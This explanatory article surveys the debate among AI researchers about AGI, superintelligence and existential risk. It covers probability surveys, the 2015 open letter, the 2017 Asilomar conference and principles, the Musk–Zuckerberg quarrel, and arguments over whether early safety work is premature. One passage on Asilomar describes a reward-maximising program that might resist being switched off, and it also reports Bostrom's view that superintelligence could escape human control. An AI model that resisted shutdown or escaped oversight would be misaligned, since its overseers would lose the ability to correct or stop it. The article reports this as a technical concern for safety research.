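# Why AI researchers disagree about the future of their field: the 2017 debate on AI risk and the evidence since

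## What do AI researchers disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with building machines that can do what people do with their minds. Its researchers have disagreed for decades about where the work is leading. Some expect machines to match or surpass people at most mental work, perhaps within a few decades, and think such machines could be very dangerous. Others think those machines are too remote to plan for, or that worrying about them draws attention away from the harm existing systems already do. The debate gained wide public attention in 2017, when its best-known participants were the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, and it has continued since.

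In 2017 a typical AI system could do little beyond one kind of job, such as recognising speech, labelling images or translating text. As of December 2026, a single general model can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

### Four questions in one dispute

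People who argue about the future of AI are often answering different questions: when machines might match people, whether they could then go far beyond us, whether that would be dangerous, and what deserves attention and money now. These questions are best considered separately because the answer to one does not determine the answer to the next.

A machine that matches people is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. It is called "general" in contrast to narrow AI, which handles a single job such as playing chess. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed definition beyond that. Some commentators deny that AGI will ever arrive, while Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that current models have already reached a kind of AGI.

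The predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can change a lot depending on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten mental abilities with equal weight. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, scored 57 percent on that scale, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Such a system might do a great deal of valuable work and still lack the full range of human mental abilities.

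People also forecast different events. Sarma and colleagues explain that computer scientists tend to predict when a capable system will first exist, probably inside the company that built it, while economists tend to predict when the economy will visibly change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. But vocabulary doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

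Researchers also disagree about whether machines could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularise the word "superintelligence", includes scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among these domains. Writers often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, a habit that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises. This hides a step in the argument, because someone can expect AGI within ten years and still doubt that anything much more intelligent will follow soon. Those who do expect it to follow often have in mind an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes very fast.

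Debates about the dangers of AI often use the terms "existential risk" and "alignment". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or power, so a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs would count. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because a machine can reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. Baum (2016), a researcher on catastrophic risks writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives a modest example and an extreme one: a drone programmed to kill terrorists that also kills civilians, and a superintelligence designed to work on the stock market that ends up physically attacking people. Both involve the same technical problem of avoiding harmful side effects while pursuing another goal. How bad the result would be depends on how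 capable the machine is and whether anyone can stop it, and researchers disagree about both.

Researchers also disagree about what deserves attention and money now, which is a question about what to do as well as what will happen. The usual division is between near-term concerns about AI that exists or soon will (bias, misinformation, job loss, unsafe products) and long-term concerns about future AI that could match or exceed people across most tasks.

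Researchers can agree about the future of AI and still disagree about what to do now. Suppose two of them think that AGI will probably arrive around 2060, that superintelligence could follow, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in twenty. One wants a large research programme immediately, because learning to control such machines might take all the available time and a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything is intolerable. The other doubts that anyone can do useful safety work on a machine whose design is unknown, and would rather fund work on the software some courts use to assess defendants, which may be treating Black defendants unfairly today. They disagree about what early research can achieve, what else the money could buy, and how much weight to give to people who are not yet born.

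In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces much of the interest in distant AI to the principle that all human lives matter equally. If they do, then arguably future lives matter equally too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. Anyone who accepts this has reason to care about a small chance of catastrophe, even one centuries away. Many people don't accept it, or accept it but doubt that they can do anything useful so far ahead.

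*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of those who received a summary of the alignment problem, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### How to read a survey of probabilities

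Much of the evidence about what researchers believe comes from surveys like that one. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of their respondents how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5 percent, which is the figure people quote most, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

Both figures summarise the same answers. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, just as in the survey. If the most worried of the five had answered 95 percent instead of 55, the median would have stayed the same and the mean would have risen to 24.2. The median therefore shows what the respondent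 in the middle thinks, but not how worried the most worried people are. The mean takes their answers into account, but a few very high ones can pull it up. Writers will naturally prefer the median if they want the risk to look small and the mean if they want it to look large.

Neither figure shows a consensus. In the group of five, only one person thinks the risk is 5 percent. In the real survey, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at roughly 20 percent or higher. The median would be the same if everyone had answered 5 percent, even though there would then be no disagreement.

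The median measures researchers' opinions, not the risk itself. An engineer can test a thousand bolts to estimate how often they fail, but nobody can repeat the coming century to count how often AI causes a disaster. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI with no known talent for forecasting. The answers also depended on the wording. The researchers asked another 661 people about a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent, higher than for the broader question. But the narrower event is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version, but the discrepancy makes it hard to treat either number as a measurement of the risk.

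An estimate of risk can also depend on an unstated assumption about how fast AI will improve. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in May and June 2026, asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. Some apparent disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations about the speed of progress.

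Even an exact figure for the risk would not settle how much priority it deserves. Some people find a 5 percent risk reassuring, while others would refuse to board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

### From Good's warning to the open letter

The worry is almost as old as the field. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

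People usually remember Good's paper as a warning, but it was also hopeful. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Such confidence was common. The field had begun at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many who attended predicted a machine as intelligent as a human within a generation, according to Brewminate, a popular history site. Progress was much slower. In 1974, after criticism from the mathematician James Lighthill and pressure from Congress, the American and British governments stopped funding undirected AI research.

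Funding and optimism returned in the early 1980s, largely because of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These programs could be useful within their speciality but make absurd mistakes just outside it. Nilsson (2010), a computer scientist and historian of the field, repeats a story about John McCarthy, one of its founders, who told the medical program MYCIN that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. MYCIN did not flag the error. At a conference in 1984, leading researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", and one began within a few years. Companies closed, and between 1987 and 1989 the American military's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme from $47 million to $31 million. One of Nilsson's own projects was among those cut.

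By Baum's account, these winters led most researchers to give up trying to build human-level machines and turn to narrow applications, and talk of the distant future came to seem disreputable. Some feared that it would bring back the cycle of hype and disappointment. So when people outside the field began to predict superintelligence again in the 2010s, many researchers had a professional reason to be wary, besides any technical one, because the field had suffered before for making large promises.

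Deep learning changed researchers' attitudes. It uses neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of connected units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers on a large number of examples. In 2012 a deep neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies were soon using the method for speech, translation and much else. These successes gave researchers more reason to care about existing AI and made the old predictions about human-level machines seem less fanciful.

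In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could escape human control and that people should prepare well in advance. Musk, Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and newspapers reported them.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before, brought many of the people involved in the debate to a hotel in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists separate sessions on jobs and the economy, how and when human-level AI might come, and law and liability. Bostrom and Musk both spoke at an afternoon titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The organisers admitted no journalists, so that people could talk freely.

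The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 8,000. Musk gave $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

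The list of signatories is surprising in hindsight. Bostrom and Musk signed, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though both became prominent critics of the fear of superintelligence. The wording helps to explain how they could all agree. The signatories asked for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They gave no date for AGI and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. They also did not say how research money should be divided between the machines of the day and those that might come later.

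People soon disagreed about the questions the letter had left open. According to Baum's summary, Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that AI more than 25 years away was not worth worrying about. Six weeks later, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that it could be worth worrying about.

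## What happened in the public debate of 2017?

The year began with an attempt to reach agreement. From 5 to 8 January 2017, the Future of Life Institute followed up its Puerto Rico meeting with one at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to work out safety rules for genetic engineering, and people still cite that meeting as a model of scientists regulating themselves.

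*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and names 157 attendees. They included Musk, Bostrom and Russell, as well as LeCun, Etzioni and Andrew Ng (then at the Chinese technology company Baidu), three of the best-known doubters about superintelligence. Economists and lawyers also attended, as did Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, two researchers concerned with the social effects of existing AI. Most of the scientific organisers were computer scientists, including Russell. Musk was one of the sponsors.

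Superintelligence took up one afternoon of the conference. The other sessions dealt with jobs, the obstacles to human-level AI, and law and ethics. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander joked that this mixture let eminent researchers tell their friends that they had come to hear about unemployment and had only happened to be nearby when Musk spoke. One popular talk, about "breaking the taboo" on safety research, included the story of a young researcher who had hidden an interest in the subject from a professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

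Alexander also reported a technical idea that helps explain why some guests wanted to start early. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and is trained to collect as many as it can. A very capable program of this kind might resist being switched off, because it would then collect no more. If the program instead used rewards as evidence of what people want, and remained uncertain about their wishes, a person reaching for the switch would be further evidence, and the program would have a reason to allow the shutdown. The technical people at Asilomar thought this could work but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up, which is easier to do before everyone depends on the old version.

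### "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?"

On the afternoon of 7 January, nine people sat on a panel with this title: Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the writer Sam Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The physicist Max Tegmark asked them whether superintelligence was possible and whether it would happen. According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, they all thought it possible, and nearly all expected it to happen. Bostrom said "probably". Musk said "No", and the audience laughed. Metz (2018) explains in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, an article for *The New York Times*, that everyone in the room knew Musk thought superintelligence was both possible and very dangerous.

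The panel disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass human intelligence. Musk said that once a machine was as smart as the most inventive human, it might be only days before it was smarter than all of humanity combined. Others expected that step to take years. Selman doubted that AI would overtake people at a single moment, because it is a collection of techniques and would pass people in some areas well before others.

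Big Think's account of the panel quotes Harris as saying that people find it consoling to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. He argued that this is a comfort only if they know how long it will take to learn to build it safely, and that nobody does. Asked about a good outcome, Musk said people would need a fast connection between their brains and computers, and AI would have to be available to everyone, since a small group that controlled it could become dictators. A few months later, he unveiled Neuralink, a company that aimed to build such a connection.

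The panel's near-unanimity is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because LeCun, Etzioni and Ng were not on it. LeCun and Etzioni had spoken that morning about human-level AI, and Ng the day before about automation. LeCun did join the discussion later that afternoon, when a second panel discussed technical research. A newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, mentions a back-and-forth between LeCun and MIRI's director, Nate Soares.

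### Twenty-three principles

The organisers also wanted to find out whether the guests had a shared vision of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they first condensed opinions from existing reports on AI into a list of principles. Then they surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, proposed new principles and sometimes produced several rival versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked everyone which versions they supported, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

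Alexander thought most of them were platitudes and was amused to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. Some rolled their eyes, but a friend reported that guests at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

The 90 percent threshold applied to each principle separately, so it did not require 90 percent of the guests to accept the whole list. If a different tenth of the guests had rejected each of ten principles, every guest would have rejected one of them. The procedure also removed whatever divided people most, so it was a poor way to measure how much the guests disagreed, though a good way to find common ground.

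Even so, the result went further than the 2015 open letter, since the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mentions both superintelligence and existential risks. Eighteen principles cover research and ethics, and many of these apply to existing technology. For instance, people should control the data they generate, and a competent human authority should be able to check the reasons for any decision that a machine helps a court to make. The last five are headed "Longer-term Issues". One would allow people to develop superintelligence only if it served widely shared ethical ideals and benefited everyone, not just one country or organisation. Another calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves.

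The wording of these five principles made them easier to support than they might seem. Under one, efforts to deal with catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is roughly a disaster's size multiplied by its probability, so someone who thought the probability was one in ten would read this as a call for an enormous research programme, while someone who thought it was practically zero could sign without having to do anything.

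The "Capability Caution" principle shows the same thing. Its advice was to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there was no consensus. Two computer scientists, Dan Weld of the University of Washington and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, both signed but interpreted it differently. Weld agreed with it because he thought a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might come very soon, and he was much more worried about job loss and terrorists using AI. Yampolskiy took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and to prepare for that.

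More than 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The total eventually reached 5,720. Fewer than a third of the signatories, 1,797, were researchers in AI and robotics, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both signed.

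The people who wrote the principles may not have been representative of AI researchers. They attended by invitation, and the institute that organised the event already took existential risk seriously and had given some of them grants. Alexander noticed that most were American or European, and that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whose cooperation they would need to prevent an arms race. He also wrote that the conference did a great job of convincing everyone that they all agreed on the value of alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

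Blue and Hogan (2024) are much harsher in *Getting democracy wrong*. They argue that the conference promoted concern for the distant future at the expense of people whom AI was already harming, gave the public no say, and helped the industry control its own regulation. They wrongly put attendance at over 1,000 and list Whittaker among the absent critics, although Whittaker was there and Crawford spoke on a panel. But they are right that the public had no part in the conference, and Conn's list does not include others they name, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who were then graduate students and later became leading critics of bias in AI. The principles are therefore good evidence that sceptics and worriers could sign the same document, but not of what the profession as a whole believed.

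### A speech and a barbecue

The public quarrel began in the summer. On 15 July Musk spoke to a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island. According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), he first asked some of them to lift their states' bans on Tesla selling cars directly to customers. Then Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people, but that AI posed a worse problem than job losses, calling it "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

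e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript, shows that there was an argument behind the alarm. Governments usually regulate an industry after many bad things have happened. That is tolerable with cars, aircraft and drugs, Musk said, because their failures harm some people and leave society standing. With AI it would be too late. Companies could not be expected to slow down by themselves either, since any company that did so would lose to its competitors. Only a regulator could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that going on was safe.

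This is a reasonable argument if the danger is real and might arrive with little warning. Musk offered little evidence for this beyond having seen "the most cutting edge AI". David Ha, a researcher at Google, replied on Twitter that he had seen it too and was "not impressed at all". WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reports that some of the governors also doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. Musk told them the first step was only for the government to gain "insight" into the state of research.

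Many researchers were annoyed. Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, complained that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. But the critics also disagreed with one another, as shown by the replies Scharping (2017) collected for the magazine *Discover* in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

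Etzioni opposed any new regulation, and wrote that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk's remarks alarmist but agreed that AI should be regulated, and wanted governments to start immediately. He wanted the rules to cover "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the use of personal data by large companies. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, thought Musk's fear was legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early, and warned that restrictions would help China.

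Mark Zuckerberg joined the debate on Sunday 23 July, while answering questions live on Facebook. According to the journalist Catherine Clifford, one viewer had seen an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said that he was optimistic, that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that doing so was "pretty irresponsible".

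The careers website The Ladders quotes Zuckerberg as saying that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. He also accepted that people could use any technology for good or bad and had to be careful about what they built. That remark, which Lui (2017) includes in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, got much less attention.

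Early on 25 July Musk answered on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the benefits of AI, in which he mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject better than Musk had suggested.

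Zuckerberg and Musk were mostly talking about different kinds of AI. Zuckerberg meant the AI of the next five years or so, which would drive cars and read scans, while Musk meant AI that might come later and be more capable than any person. Someone could believe both that near-term AI will save many lives and that later AI could be a catastrophe. But the two disagreed about whether to slow down, since the pause Musk wanted might delay the benefits Zuckerberg described. Neither said much about how much harm the delay would do or how likely the catastrophe was.

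A few hours after Musk's tweet, Ng, who had by then left Baidu, gave a third opinion at an event in San Francisco. He said, "I don't see a clear path for AI to surpass human-level intelligence". He thought society was paying too much attention to evil AI and too little to the people who would lose their jobs, many of whom did not know they were at risk. Blaise Zerega, the editor of the technology site VentureBeat, called him "a voice of reason". Ng did not share Musk's fears, but he also disagreed with Zuckerberg, because he thought AI would soon do serious harm.

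### The dinner behind the quarrel

Musk's claim to have "talked to Mark about this" was true. Metz revealed in 2018 that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner on 19 November 2014, after Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Zuckerberg, two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives spent the evening trying to change Musk's mind, but failed. According to LeCun, one of the researchers, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

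The call was consistent with Musk's fears, since a person can want narrow AI for cars and still fear a superintelligence. The dinner is more interesting because Musk spent several hours in private with one of the world's leading AI researchers, and nobody appears to have changed their mind. Their disagreement was therefore not simply a result of never having heard each other's arguments.

Metz also obtained a recording of a later argument, at a private conference that Amazon held in Palm Springs in March 2018. Harris warned that a race between developers might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." Etzioni then came up from the audience and said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument"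 among AI scientists. His description of who was worried was too sweeping, since Russell had been warning about the problem for years, and Hassabis and Selman had both sat on the Asilomar panel. Surveys are needed to show how common their opinion was among AI scientists.

### How the newspapers told it

Journalists first presented the July dispute as a fight between Musk and the scientists. Fulton Schools' *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, on a university page about Kambhampati's news appearances, lists a headline in which top researchers "SLAMMED" Musk. After the barbecue, journalists presented the dispute as a fight between two billionaires, as in the headlines of SiliconANGLE's *Elon vs. Mark* (2017) and the news agency AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). AFP presented the quarrel as a sign of a rift over whether intelligent machines would be a blessing or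 a curse. The BBC wrote that the pair represented "two distinct groups", one believing that AI's benefits would outweigh its negatives and the other that it could destroy humanity.

This version had an obvious appeal to editors, since both men were famous, both had been rude, and the story needed no technical explanation. But neither was an AI researcher. They owned or ran companies that employed AI researchers, and both had a financial stake in the outcome. Most of the experts who had spoken that month fit neither of the BBC's two groups. Walsh wanted regulation but did not believe in an imminent threat, and Ng expected machines to cause mass unemployment without ever rivaling a human mind. Hassabis, who knew far more about AI than either of the two businessmen, told Metz that he found both their views extreme. The BBC's two propositions were also compatible, since AI could be likely to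 do great good and still have some chance of ending in disaster.

The phrase "killer robots" added to the confusion. VentureBeat used it in a headline about Ng to mean superintelligence, while other writers used it to mean weapons that the armed forces might soon buy. *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017) describes how this sort of coverage felt to a newcomer to the field. Rahtz had started out excited about AI, but two years of hearing from economists, philosophers and the mass media had left him with a persistent unease he found hard to define.

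### From weapons to bias

On 20 August, 116 founders of technology companies, including Musk, released a letter to the United Nations about weapons that can kill without a human decision. They warned of a "Pandora's box" and offered technical advice to a UN committee studying the issue. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* reported that the founders had called for a ban. Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, pointed out that the letter did not explicitly call for one, although one of its organisers had suggested that it did.

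The letter had little to do with the July quarrel, although Musk was involved in both. An autonomous weapon does not need to be intelligent to be dangerous. Walsh, the letter's lead organiser, had argued for years that the problem with such weapons was that they were too stupid to reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. He could therefore campaign alongside Musk five weeks after calling him an alarmist.

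Etzioni returned to regulation on 1 September, in an opinion article for *The New York Times*. He still thought that Musk was confusing science with science fiction, and still opposed slowing AI research, but he now proposed three rules for AI systems in use. The laws that apply to a system's human operator should apply to the system too, so that nobody could escape blame by saying that the AI did it. An AI system should make clear that it is not human. It should also not keep or pass on confidential information without the source's permission. None of these rules depends on a view about superintelligence. In July Etzioni had compared the regulation of AI to global warming, so this was a noticeable shift, though he could fairly say that he wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not the research.

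That autumn Brooks and the Google researcher François Chollet published essays arguing against the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. Other researchers tried to shift the debate to AI's social effects. In November Crawford and Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University to study these effects, including those on civil rights, work and people who already faced discrimination. The institute grew out of a symposium held with the White House in July 2016, which Crawford had co-chaired (Future of Life Institute, *Participants & Attendees*, 2017). The symposium's title limited its topic to the implications of AI "in the Near-Term".

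In December Crawford took the same concerns to NIPS, the leading conference on machine learning, in a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias". She distinguished two ways a biased system can hurt people. It can deny them something, such as a loan, a job or release on bail. Researchers had concentrated on these harms, which happen at a definite moment and are fairly easy to count. A system can also spread a demeaning picture of a group, for example when a photo service labels Black people as gorillas. This damage is slow and hard to measure, but Crawford argued that it matters in itself and can also lead to unfair decisions later. She told her audience of engineers that better mathematics alone could not fix the problem, because deciding what counts as fair is partly a social and political question.

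## Was it too early to worry about machines more capable than people?

Several of Musk's critics accepted that machines might one day surpass people, and objected only that it was much too soon to worry. Whether they were right depends on when that might happen, how long it would take to prepare, whether there would be any warning, and whether early work would help.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had been making the best-known version of the argument since February 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, he said, and people might be dying there, which would be terrible, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated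 the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and it appears again in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

Ng thought that evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and he had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was not close. Translation programs had already been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that. He concluded that people must learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was a good reason to think the methods of 2015 were not enough. But it does not rule out finding better ones within decades, and Ng admitted that he did not know how long that would take.

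He also said the prospect was so distant that he did not know how to work on it productively. This is a separate claim, and in some ways a stronger one, because if nobody can do anything useful yet, early work is a waste even if AGI is only 30 years away.

Ng's complaint that fear of evil AI distracted people from job losses does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Even if it were ten years away, panic about it might lead a society to neglect its unemployed.

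The comparison with Mars is imperfect. Overpopulation happens slowly, so census figures would give the colonists decades of warning, whereas Ng's critics feared a problem that might arrive quickly and be hard to reverse. DeepMind and a few others were also trying to build human-level AI in 2015, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to find out how many senior researchers shared this view of the date. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title for people with significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 replied (41 percent). The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Nobody chose the next 10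 years. Six people (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never.

So 74 of the 80 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and his article ran under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Etzioni's poll had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Dafoe and Russell made this the main point of their reply that November, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", an answer Etzioni used as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom would have been in the same group, because he thought earlier surveys had given too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that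 Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

The options were too broad to show much about timing either. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 4000, so Ng and Russell could have ticked the same box. Respondents could also pick only one answer. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would someone who saw no chance of it in that time, though the first has much more reason to prepare.

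Dafoe and Russell compared the risk to climate change, which nobody would ignore merely because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. The comparison shows that distance in time alone is a bad reason to neglect a danger, but not that AI deserved similar attention. By 2016 climate scientists could measure the warming and explain its cause, while nobody could measure progress towards superintelligence.

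The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni under the article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that scientists should assess the risk using data. But he did not defend inferring "not a threat" from "more than 25 years", and ended by saying that time would tell. His poll is fair evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence by 2041, but it did not measure how many of them feared it.

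### What does waiting cost?

Harris argued at Asilomar that a distant date is reassuring only if people know how long they need to prepare. Two advocates of safety research had already made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but still wanted people to start work on safety because they thought that making such machines safe would probably take several decades.

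To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that preparation takes 20 years and that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, a 15 percent chance within 20 years and a 30 percent chance within 30 years. Researchers can start now or wait ten years.

| Plan (all numbers invented) | Year in which preparation ends | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20 | 15% |
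| Wait ten years | 30 | 30% |
| Wait ten years, then need only half as long | 20 | 15% |

Waiting doubles the chance that AGI arrives before anyone is ready, from 15 to 30 percent. If one in five of those cases ended in catastrophe, and full preparation always prevented it, waiting would add three percentage points to the risk.

The 10 percent chance of arrival within 15 years is the most frightening number here, but it adds nothing to those three points because neither plan would finish in time. An early start would still help if partial preparation is worth something. People who started at once would have done three-quarters of the work by year 15, compared with a quarter for those who waited.

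Ng would reject the probabilities. If AGI is centuries away, every number in the last column is close to zero and waiting does no harm. His opponents need only believe that nobody can rule out AGI arriving soon.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a different objection, that preparation may take less time if it begins later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources used on it now cannot go to anything else. As the last row of the table shows, if ten years of progress in AI cut the necessary work in half, researchers who waited those ten years would finish in the same year as those who started immediately.

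In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson wrote that the main reason to worry already was still the possibility of "foom", a very sudden intelligence explosion, which he thought unlikely. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* replied that there were other reasons. A plausible one, which people at Asilomar gave for rebuilding reinforcement learning early, is to make changes before everyone depends on the old version.

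Waiting makes sense if Hanson's saving comes from general progress in AI. But if it comes from people spending those ten years studying the problem, someone has to start early for others to benefit from waiting.

### Would there be a warning?

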